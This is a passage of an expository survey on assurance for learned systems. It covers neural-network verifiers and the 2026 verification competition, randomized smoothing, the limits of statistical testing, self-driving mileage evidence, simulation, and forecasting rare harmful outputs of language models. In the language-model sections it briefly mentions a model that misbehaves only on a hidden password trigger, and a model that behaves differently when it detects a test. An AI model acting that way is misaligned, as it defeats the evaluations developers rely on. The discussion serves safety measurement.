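The verifier can choose the slope of the lower line, since ReLU(z) ≥ αz for any α between 0 and 1. If it picks slope 1 for the first unit and slope 0 for the second, it proves only that y ≥ x, so y is at least −1. If the slopes are equal, x cancels again and the limit is 0, which is exact. In larger networks the best slopes are not obvious, so the verifier adjusts them step by step to tighten the final limit. These slopes are the α in α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition.

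In a network with many layers, the gaps between the lines and the true values accumulate, and the final limit may be too loose to prove the property. The verifier then uses a method called branch and bound. It picks a hidden unit that could be active or inactive and treats each possibility as a separate case. It computes new limits for both cases, sets aside any case where the new limits prove the property, and splits the others again. If no cases remain, the verifier has proved the property.

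Splitting on a unit deep inside the network adds a constraint, such as "this sum is positive", that doesn't correspond to a simple range of inputs. α,β-CROWN includes the constraint in its calculation with a weight, β, which it adjusts along with α. Graphics processors let it work on many cases at once. For smaller networks, it can also pass the problem to a general-purpose optimisation program.

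α,β-CROWN and adversarial training both search by following gradients, but a poor search by α,β-CROWN doesn't make the network look more robust than it is. Apart from rounding errors, every permitted choice of α and β gives a valid limit. A poor choice only makes the limit looser, so the verifier may return "unknown" for a robust network but does not return "proved" for a fragile one.

### Randomized smoothing

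Bound propagation has to track the calculation through every layer, which becomes harder as networks grow. Randomized smoothing avoids this because it needs only the network's outputs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave the method its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

The method starts with any classifier f and an image x. A program adds random noise drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and runs f on the result. It repeats this many times with fresh noise, and the smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often.

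Suppose that f labels the noisy images "cat" with probability p, which is more than one half. An attacker who alters x by δ also shifts all the noisy versions of it. When the shift is small compared with σ, most of the noisy images that were likely before are still likely, so the probability of "cat" cannot fall far. At worst it falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The length of the alteration, ‖δ‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. "Cat" keeps its majority as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, for example, g returns "cat" for every alteration shorter than 0.58.

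The guarantee is statistical because nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network. The program estimates p from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit, which typically has a 0.1% chance of being too high, so a certificate can be wrong through bad luck in the sampling. Larger samples allow larger guarantees. If all of 1,000 noisy images are classified as "cat", the guaranteed length is 2.46σ, and with 100,000 it is 3.81σ. That many runs can be a burden on small devices. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) used a sample of 100,000 on an NVIDIA Jetson board but only 10,000 on a Raspberry Pi in one set of tests.

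The guarantee also covers only g, because the proof concerns a majority vote over noisy images. The original network f may still misread x after a tiny alteration. A company that certified g but released f because it ran faster would have no guarantee for its product.

Smoothing works better when the limit applies to the overall length of an alteration than when it applies to each pixel value separately. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 produces an alteration of length 1.74 after rescaling the values to between 0 and 1. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 samples, smoothing can cover alterations only up to length 0.95. Increasing σ extends the guarantee, but f then has to recognise noisier images. For this reason, researchers mostly use other methods when the limit applies to each pixel value.

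### Clean, attacked and certified accuracy on one task

Researchers have compared attacks and proofs most often on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 in each pixel value. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz-based methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" for certified accuracy in this setting. These methods limit how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) reported a network of this kind with a certified accuracy of about 40%.

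| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader on RobustBench, April 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% | none listed |
| Lipschitz-based network of Zhang and colleagues | about 55% | at least the certified figure | about 40% |
| Seven-layer network in Ladner and colleagues | 57.19% | at most 36.83% | 35.49% |

The best result under attack is more than 30 percentage points above the best certified result in the table. The two figures belong to different networks, so the gap does not measure how much real robustness the proofs miss.

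For the seven-layer network, we can calculate how much the proofs miss. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images. It proved that the network classified 35.49% of them correctly under every permitted alteration, and it ran out of time on 1.34%. For the rest, the network misclassified the original image or the verifier found an alteration that caused an error. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 35.49% and 36.83%. Of the gap between clean accuracy and proven accuracy, at most 1.34 percentage points come from the verifier's failure to complete a proof, and at least 20 points come from images that the network classifies correctly until they are altered.

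With changes of up to only 2 in each pixel value, the proofs leave more doubt. The benchmark includes two networks for this setting:

| Network, changes of up to 2 | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |

The wider network has clearly lower certified accuracy, but it may be the more robust of the two, because the verifier ran out of time on more than twice as many images for it as for the narrower network. These timeouts could account for more than half of the wider network's 25-point drop from clean to certified accuracy.

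Nobody can do the same calculation for the RobustBench leader, because its score comes only from attacks and so gives only an upper limit on its robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the network's design as WideResNet-94-16, which is also far deeper than the seven-layer networks that were hard to verify fully with α,β-CROWN.

Training a classifier to be robust lowers its accuracy on ordinary images, even when no proof of robustness is required. The reference classifier with ordinary training in *VanillaBench* (2026) scores 99.44% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, almost six points more than the RobustBench leader. Accuracy falls further when researchers want a certified figure, because they generally have to train a network that today's verifiers can handle. On this task, such networks misclassify more than 40% of ordinary images. Weak verifiers therefore also do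 harm indirectly, by restricting which networks people can usefully build.

### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organisers run neural-network verifiers on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. It has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report 8 teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 results cover 13 verifiers and 24 sets.

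α,β-CROWN won, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak produced it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it had no incorrect results in the main track.

Konstantin Kaulen wrote an entry called SuperSimple as a baseline. It used a PGD attack followed by bound propagation, with no splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not many fewer than the winner, but only 544 proofs. It ran without a graphics processor, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a simple attack was enough to find most of the faults that any entry found, while most of the proofs needed more elaborate methods.

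The participants propose the problems, vote on which ones belong in the main track, and can adjust their verifiers to suit them, so the 94% is not a success rate for neural networks in general. Some proposers also remove problems that are too easy. The ACAS Xu networks are still included, with 186 problems and a time limit of 116 seconds for each. Some of those problems originally took days or never finished.

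The verifiers make mistakes. The penalty for an incorrect result is 150 points, as much as 15 correct ones earn. Of the 13 verifiers, 8 had at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. Agate had 955, partly because of a late bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples.

These numbers probably undercount false proofs. When two verifiers disagree, the organisers accept the one that reports a fault only if its counterexample works. If every verifier misses a fault, a false "proved" may go unnoticed. The problem set SoundnessBench addresses this with faults designed to be hard for attacks to find. Another, SAT ReLU, does so by turning logic puzzles with known answers into networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their NP-completeness proof. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term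 goal is for verifiers to supply proofs that another program can check.

The largest network in the competition was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winner must have settled some of the 18 problems about this network, by proof or counterexample, because its total score was too high for it to have failed on all of them. Some of these problems allowed an attacker to change a single pixel, and others allowed slight changes to all 150,528 input values. The size of a network is therefore only a rough guide to how much anyone has verified about it.

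### A compiler with a proof

Formal verification has a longer record in ordinary software, including an unusually thorough test of whether the proofs' guarantees hold. A compiler translates a program that people can read into instructions for a processor. CompCert, a C compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French research institute INRIA, has a computer-checked proof that its main stages preserve the meaning of the program.

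In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested the verified compiler CompCert alongside widely used compilers such as GCC and LLVM. They used a tool called Csmith to generate random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

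Csmith at first found errors in CompCert too, including six mistranslations that came from its front end, which the proof did not yet cover. In one, CompCert reversed the result of comparing −1 with a value that could only be 0 or 1. Leroy then extended the proof to cover more of the front end. Csmith also showed that CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a certain number. The program that turns the compiler's output into machine code caught the resulting errors.

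The researchers found no mistranslations in CompCert's verified parts, and the errors they did find in CompCert were in parts the proof did not cover. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could find no mistranslations. The other compilers all had bugs in the middle stages, where a compiler rearranges a program to make it faster. The study is strong evidence that proof can remove a whole class of errors from complicated software.

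### The limits of proof for frontier models

A compiler is well suited to proof because it has a precise specification, which is that the translated program must do what the original does. Engineers can also write the compiler and its proof together. Developers of a large language model, however, cannot define mathematically what it means for every answer to be honest or harmless, and training produces the model's behaviour without also producing a proof that it is correct.

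Size is another obstacle. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion adjustable numbers, more than a thousand times as many as the largest network in VNN-COMP 2026. Language models also use the transformer design, which is harder to bound than a plain ReLU network. The competition's two vision transformers had about 70,000 adjustable numbers each, and their designers made them shallow and narrow, and replaced one standard component, so that verifiers could handle them.

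One set of problems in the competition, safeNLP, does involve language. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network then sorts the lists into two classes. One version is meant to recognise people asking whether they are talking to a robot, and another deals with medical questions. The verifier checks that the small network gives the same answer for every list in a box surrounding the lists for several rewordings of a sentence. The proof does not cover the language model, so if the model turns another rewording into a list outside the box, the result does not apply to that sentence.

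Randomized smoothing works on large networks, but its guarantee covers only small numerical changes to an input. A person trying to make a chatbot misbehave can write an entirely different message. A stronger guarantee would require someone to define the whole set of relevant messages and what counts as an acceptable reply to each.

Researchers are also working on narrower targets. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers research on proofs about the code that AI systems write, the software that surrounds a model, and the measures that contain it. Such methods might one day support limits on the probability of failure like those engineers use for jet engines and nuclear reactors. According to the Consensus, however, they cannot yet give strong assurance about frontier systems.

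## How much testing and simulation can show

Developers who can't prove that a system meets its specification can still run it many times and count the failures. Suppose a fault affects one-thousandth of the input space, and a tester tries 1,000 inputs at random. Each input misses the fault with probability 0.999, so all of them miss it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A clean result is still good evidence against larger faults, since one affecting one-hundredth of the space would escape all 1,000 tests with a probability of only about 0.004%.

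### Counting trials without a failure

Let p be the probability that the system fails on one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p chooses n so that a system with rate p would pass only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so n is about 3/p. Conversely, after n trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Showing that a system fails less than once in a thousand trials takes 2,995 trials without a failure at 95% confidence and 4,603 at 99%.

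The 95% figure means that a system that fails once in a thousand trials or more often has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. The probability that this particular system is good enough also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

Good systems often fail such a test. A system that fails once in 10,000 trials, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials. A tester who wants to allow for one failure needs about 4,740 trials. If the developers fix the fault instead, the tester has to restart the count, because the fix may have introduced another fault.

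The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define a classifier's probability of failure as a sum over all inputs x:

p = Σ P(x) × [1 if the classifier is wrong on x, 0 if it is right]

The operational profile, P(x), is the probability that input x comes up in use. A fault in one-thousandth of the possible inputs may affect a tenth of the inputs that people send, or none of them. An attacker chooses inputs deliberately instead of drawing them from the profile. Random testing may show that a model misreads fewer than one image in a million, but someone who knows how to find such an image can use it every time.

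Testing also depends on recognising failures. In *Testing System Intelligence*, Sifakis (2023) says a test needs a generator, which supplies the inputs, and an oracle, a program or expert that judges the outputs. The oracle for an image classifier can be a list of correct labels, but a doctor may have to judge a chatbot's medical advice. If the oracle overlooks half the failures, the tester needs twice as many trials to get the same evidence.

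Even if every test result is judged correctly, the number of trials can support only the claim that failures are rare, not that there are none. This weaker claim is enough for many purposes.

### One failure in a billion hours

The most critical equipment on civil airliners is usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why this figure is reasonable. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just meets the requirement has about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

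By the 3/p rule, a tester would need 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one unit or 340 years for a thousand units running at the same time.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli examined the ways around this problem and found none practical for flight-control software. They used a stricter requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A single unit that just met it would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 units, the average wait would still be 114 years, and they thought developers could rarely afford more than ten.

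Faster testing helps some systems. If R is the time needed to test one input, K the number of inputs per hour of use, t the length of a flight and P the permitted probability of failure per flight, the expected test time is about

RKt / P

A flight controller that handles ten inputs a second needs the full 1.14 million years of testing if it is tested at its normal speed. A system that receives one input a day, but can be tested on each in a tenth of a second, would need 1.32 years. Butler and Finelli accepted this exception but doubted it would help much, because slow systems usually do more computing per input and checking an answer may take longer than producing it.

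Computing has become far cheaper since 1993. A developer who could run a million copies of the flight software at once would need about 14 months of testing. But the copies would fly a simulated aircraft, so the result would depend on how accurate the simulator is.

Another way to save time is to extrapolate from the bugs already found. Testers record how a program's failure rate falls as programmers fix its bugs, fit a curve and predict the rate after the last fix. One program in Butler and Finelli's data went from failing on 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six stages. The fitted line implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and that finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years.

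Littlewood and Strigini describe the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the expected time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time, but total testing time rose from 22 times the expected time to 70 times. Testing tends to find frequent faults first, so later testing is a search for rare ones, and removing a rare fault improves the failure rate only slightly. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running.

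Developers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. It is practical to test whether each version fails on as few as one run in a million. If they all fail at that rate and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three runs in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, so programmers who never met may make mistakes on the same ones.

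Voting still makes a system more reliable, as it did in experiments that Littlewood and Strigini report, but it is hard to show by how much. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably not reveal this, and a tester who concluded that they were independent could overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred. Butler and Finelli saw only two options, neither of which they found "very appealing": to accept a lower standard or to stop expecting tests to confirm the high one.

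### What evidence from before the test can add

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, such as who built it, how earlier versions performed and any proofs about its design. Littlewood and Strigini used Bayes' rule, which combines earlier beliefs with new data, to work out how much this knowledge can contribute.

They began with an observer who knows nothing beforehand and sees t₀ hours of running without a failure. For this observer, the chance that the system runs for a further t hours without failing is

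t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, an observer should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. By the same reasoning, giving even odds on a billion hours would require a billion hours without a failure.

Earlier evidence changes the formula. In its simplest form it adds b hours to t₀, as if the observer had already watched the system run for b hours without a failure:

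(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)

If the goal is a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the tester has time for only 1,000 hours of testing, then b, the prior evidence measured in failure-free hours, has to be 999,000. The observer must have been nearly convinced before the test began, because the test supplies only a thousandth of the evidence.

A developer's track record might provide some of this confidence. If a method has produced n successful products in n attempts, and the observer had no prior opinion of it, the probability that the next product will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the eleventh product still has a one-in-twelve chance of failing. Even this estimate is generous, because a product succeeds only if it meets the ultra-high target, and developers seldom know whether their earlier products did.

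Proof might give more assurance than testing. Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance about small, well-understood programs, but in 1993 they knew of no program for which a proof had done so. CompCert, the C compiler with the computer-checked proof, is probably the best sign that this has changed. Even with a proof, some doubt remains, because its assumptions may be false.

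Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining several kinds of evidence improves the result, though not dramatically. The size of the improvement depends heavily on how strong the earlier evidence is. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) consider experts who are not certain of their claims about a failure probability. If an expert is 99% sure that a shutdown system fails on fewer than one demand in 100,000, the remaining 1% of doubt could, in the worst case, cover a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand could then be as high as 1%.

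Testing removes most of that doubt, because a system that fails often would soon fail in testing. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the chance of failure on the next demand is at most about 1.4 in 100,000, even on the worst assumptions about the expert's doubt. An observer who started from ignorance would put it at about one in a thousand after the same trials. Strong earlier evidence can therefore matter far more than the test, provided the expert's 99% confidence is justified. If the expert should have been only 50% sure, the limit rises to about 29 in 100,000.

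The case against statistical testing therefore applies only to systems with extreme reliability requirements. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000. A tester can check that figure with about 30,000 trials without a failure. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, says that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. In his view, standards are therefore unlikely to require such measurement, and engineers who only follow a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

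Official guidance has differed on the use of statistical testing for software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends it for validating software at the most demanding safety level, while acknowledging that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. The aviation guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini quote describe good practice but set no numerical target for software errors, because no available method could support one.

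### Miles on the road

In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The trial-count formula gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

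Real self-driving fleets have crashes, so they must drive farther to demonstrate their safety than a fleet with none would. To estimate its death rate to within 20%, a fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the death rate of human drivers. If its cars were actually 20% safer than human drivers, the fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they were safer.

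| What the fleet would show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
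| A rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously, almost always with a trained person behind the wheel.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project, had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel. It reported that its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death.

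Waymo's more detailed figures run to March 2026 and cover 220.6 million miles in five metropolitan areas. The reductions it reports imply that its cars had about 156 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 863. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, its cars had about 3, where human drivers would have had about 50. Chance could not plausibly explain that gap, because with three crashes on record, the 95% range for the expected number is 0.6 to 8.8, far below 50.

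RAND's prediction about deaths has held up better than its prediction about injuries. For deaths, the fleet's 270 million miles are still just short of the minimum of 275 million, which assumes no deaths. Waymo's main figures also combine deaths with serious injuries, so they don't give a death rate to compare with that of human drivers. For injuries, the fleet has passed all three of RAND's thresholds. The difference from human drivers was also much larger than the 20% in RAND's example, and a larger difference takes fewer miles to detect.

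These are Waymo's own figures, but outsiders can check part of them. The company takes its crash data from reports it must file with the federal road-safety regulator, publishes the report numbers, and bases its method on peer-reviewed papers, several by its own staff. People don't report all their crashes to the police, so the company raises its estimate of the human injury rate. It makes no such correction for serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are. It adjusts for where in each city the cars drive but not for the time of day, and crashes are more common late at night.

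The results also apply only to the places and vehicles they came from. The human benchmark excludes motorways, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider it a limitation that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has already mapped. None of the cities in the data gets significant snow. In July 2026 Waymo said it would soon start driving without a person at the wheel in Denver, which does get snow, and that it was testing its system on a new type of car. Littlewood and Strigini had warned that nobody knows how to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another. Software updates raise a similar problem, since confirming that a small change made the cars safer could take many millions of miles of driving.

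Most of the evidence also came after the decision it might have informed. RAND had asked whether test driving could demonstrate safety before the public used the cars, and test driving still can't do so for the risk of deaths. Waymo's record comes largely from carrying passengers, so it could not have justified carrying the first ones. The company says it carries out a formal safety review before each deployment, and that review has to rely on evidence other than hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

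### How simulation finds rare failures

Simulation is the main way to get more driving before release. An engineer starts with a scenario model, which lists the situations a car may meet and how often each occurs. Recordings of real traffic provide data for the model, such as how often pedestrians step into the road and how much warning they give. The simulator also needs rules for what happens next, including how fast the car brakes and what its cameras would record.

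The simplest way to estimate the car's collision rate is to simulate situations as often as they occur in real traffic, run the car's software in each, and count the collisions. Suppose that a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in every 10,000 times the car drives through a junction, and that the car hits one in 50 of these pedestrians. The collision rate is then two per million drives through the junction. The engineer would have to simulate 50 million drives, nearly all of them uneventful, to see 100 collisions, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%.

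Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated runs needed. The engineer makes dangerous situations more common in the simulator, then corrects the result for that change. If P(x) is the natural probability of situation x and Q(x) is the probability with which the simulator chooses it, each collision in situation x counts as P(x)/Q(x) instead of 1. The estimated collision rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs.

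The engineer might have a pedestrian step out at the junction in half of all runs. Each collision then has a weight of (1/10,000) ÷ (1/2), or 1/5,000. In 10,000 runs there are about 5,000 pedestrians and 100 collisions, so the estimate is 100 × (1/5,000) ÷ 10,000, or two per million. This matches the earlier estimate but takes one five-thousandth of the runs.

Choosing Q is the hard part in real traffic, because a crash usually depends on several vehicles making particular moves in succession. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose it. The network controls the surrounding vehicles and learns when one of them should make a hostile move. Most moments in traffic carry no risk and don't help train the network, so the researchers removed them from the training data and joined up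 the dangerous ones. They then drove a real automated car on test tracks while a computer added virtual traffic around it. The method was between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than testing at natural frequencies. If the same factors applied to RAND's 275 million miles, a developer would need between 2,750 and 275,000 miles.

The saving depends on knowing roughly where the failures are. Suppose the car at the junction has a second fault: on one passage in 100,000, low sun blinds its camera and it hits the vehicle in front, with no pedestrian involved. This happens five times as often as the pedestrian collisions. But only 5,000 of the 10,000 runs have no pedestrian, so the engineer has about a 95% chance of never seeing it. In that case, the engineer would report a collision rate of two per million when the true rate is twelve. The method still gives the right answer on average over many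 repetitions, but someone who uses it once will probably get an estimate that is far too low.

The simulator in that example did include the sun. If its designers had left out glare, it could not have revealed the fault, no matter how many runs it completed or how fast.

Engineers therefore check the simulator against real driving. They can replay recorded encounters to see whether the simulated car brakes when the real one did, compare how often hard braking and near misses occur in simulation and on the road, and repeat some scenarios on a track. Feng and colleagues used a real car in simulated traffic, so they didn't have to simulate its brakes and steering.

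These checks work best for common events, because there are plenty of recordings of them. There are few recordings of crashes, which are what the simulator is meant to study. The real failure rate is the rate of failures the simulator reproduces plus the rate of failures it omits. Simulated miles can limit only the first rate, however many a developer runs. If no failure of an omitted kind has occurred in a million real miles, such failures could still happen up to three times per million miles, by the 3/n rule. Claiming a lower rate requires some other reason to trust the simulator. Well-tested physics provides one for braking distances, but it is much harder to find one for the behaviour of a cyclist at dusk.

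Bensalem and colleagues propose a plan for systems containing neural networks that combines tests of the whole system with detailed analysis of its learned parts, and aims for guarantees stated as probabilities. This plan, too, depends on a sufficiently accurate simulation of the system and its surroundings, and deciding how accurate it must be remains a matter of judgement. Kalra and Paddock also recommended simulation, but still expected uncertainty about safety when the first self-driving cars reached the public.

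### Estimating rare outputs of language models

Language models need similar methods because so many people use them. If developers test 10,000 requests and see no harmful answer, the harmful rate could still be three in 10,000. At a billion requests a day, that rate would produce 300,000 harmful answers.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation that works on the theory of AI safety, studied a very simple version of the problem. They tried to estimate how often small language models, given inputs from a precisely defined distribution, would choose a particular rare word or word fragment as their next output. These outputs were too rare to measure by ordinary sampling with the amount of computation the researchers allowed.

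One approach was importance sampling. A program searches for inputs that lead the model to the rare output, samples similar inputs more often, and reweights the results to correct for this, as in the junction example. The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need an example of the failure. The program runs the model on ordinary inputs, records the scores it gives to possible outputs, fits a probability distribution to those scores, and calculates how often the rare output would score highest. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two.

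Wu and Hilton nevertheless thought the field needed new methods. Importance sampling can fail, as it did with the low sun, if the search never finds the kind of input that causes the problem. For example, a model might misbehave only when a request contains a certain password, which a search is unlikely to find. Extrapolation could in principle detect such a risk from the model's inner workings, but only if the scores for ordinary inputs follow a pattern that continues into the rare cases. Their models were also tiny compared with commercial ones, and the behavior they studied, choosing a particular word, is much easier to define than giving harmful advice.

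Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied behaviour closer to what developers worry about, such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals. They estimated, for each request in a test set, the probability that the model would respond harmfully. This probability is tiny for most requests and larger for a few. They found that the largest probability in a set of requests grows predictably as the number of requests increases.

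One forecasting method converts each probability p to −ln(−ln p). On this scale, the largest values in the test set tend to fall along a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. Extending the line gives the highest probability to expect in a larger set.

As an invented example, suppose the worst request in a hundred produces the harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁶, and the worst in a thousand with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, two-thirds of its size, and a straight line on the converted scale means that it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests. The probability would then be about 0.002 for the worst request in 10,000 and about 0.017 for the worst in 100,000. For the worst in a million it would be about 0.065, or roughly one in fifteen, even though the model looked safe on a thousand requests.

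Small errors in the slope matter a lot over such distances. If the exponent shrank to three-quarters of its previous value each time, instead of two-thirds, the final figure would be about 0.02, less than a third as large. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against larger sets of requests and found that the method could predict harmful behaviour in sets up to a thousand times the size of the original. A company that tested 10,000 requests and then served a billion would be extrapolating to a set 100,000 times as large.

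The forecast also assumes that test requests come from the same population as later requests. Users who share a new way around a model's safeguards quickly change that population, and a model that can detect a test may behave differently during it. Within those limits, the method gives developers an early estimate of a risk that has not yet appeared in any of their test answers.

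## The operating assumptions behind a result

Every result of proof, testing or simulation depends on operating assumptions and may not hold where they are false. These assumptions are the φ in "if φ, then ψ". The forecast of a language model's rare failures depends on assumptions in the same way.

### What the assumptions cover

Consider the proof that a collision-avoidance network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. It makes a drone safer only under assumptions about:

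- the environment: the other aircraft moves in ways the designers allowed for;
- the input range: the distances, angles and speeds that reach the network fall within the region the proof covered;
- the hardware and arithmetic: the sensors and processor work, and the processor rounds numbers as the verifier expected;
- the operators: the person or autopilot receiving the advice acts on it;
- the identity of the system: the network on board is the one the verifier checked.

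Engineers who verify a device driver can often assume very little about its environment. They let the environment do anything within a few stated limits, including things it never does in practice, so a driver that passes will also work in reality. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) explains why this approach fails for a car in rush-hour traffic. It may be impossible to list everything that matters in the car's surroundings, and if the environment model allows too much, the verifier reports many failures that could never happen. People who share control with the car are also hard to model. Researchers can learn how human drivers behave from experiments in driving simulators, but the quality of the data limits the quality of the resulting model.

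Widening the assumed conditions (A) makes them more likely to include everything the system will meet (W), but it also makes it harder to show that the system behaves well in all of them (A ⊆ R). For example, it is easy to prove that a car never hits anything on an empty road, but the proof is nearly useless. Nobody can prove that a car will avoid every collision whatever other drivers do, because another driver can always ram it.

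### Writing the assumptions down

Makers of automated vehicles write down many of their assumptions as an operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, gives the usual definition, which is the operating conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function". These can include weather, place, time of day and road features. A hypothetical domain might be motorways with a central barrier, in daylight, at up to 100 km/h, with less than 5 mm of rain an hour. The rain limit needs a figure because neither an inspector nor the car could apply a rule that just said "no heavy rain".

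The international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) organises the terms for such descriptions into a hierarchy. A draft of it, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (ISO, 2022), did not cover how to monitor the conditions on the road. A written domain doesn't help if the car can't detect when it has left that domain, so guidance from the University of York asks for evidence that the vehicle drives safely within the domain, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for example by handing control to a human driver.

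A United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, reports that the draft rules emphasised defining the operational design domain and required manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service. But the working group postponed some topics, including a common vocabulary for describing the domain, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*.

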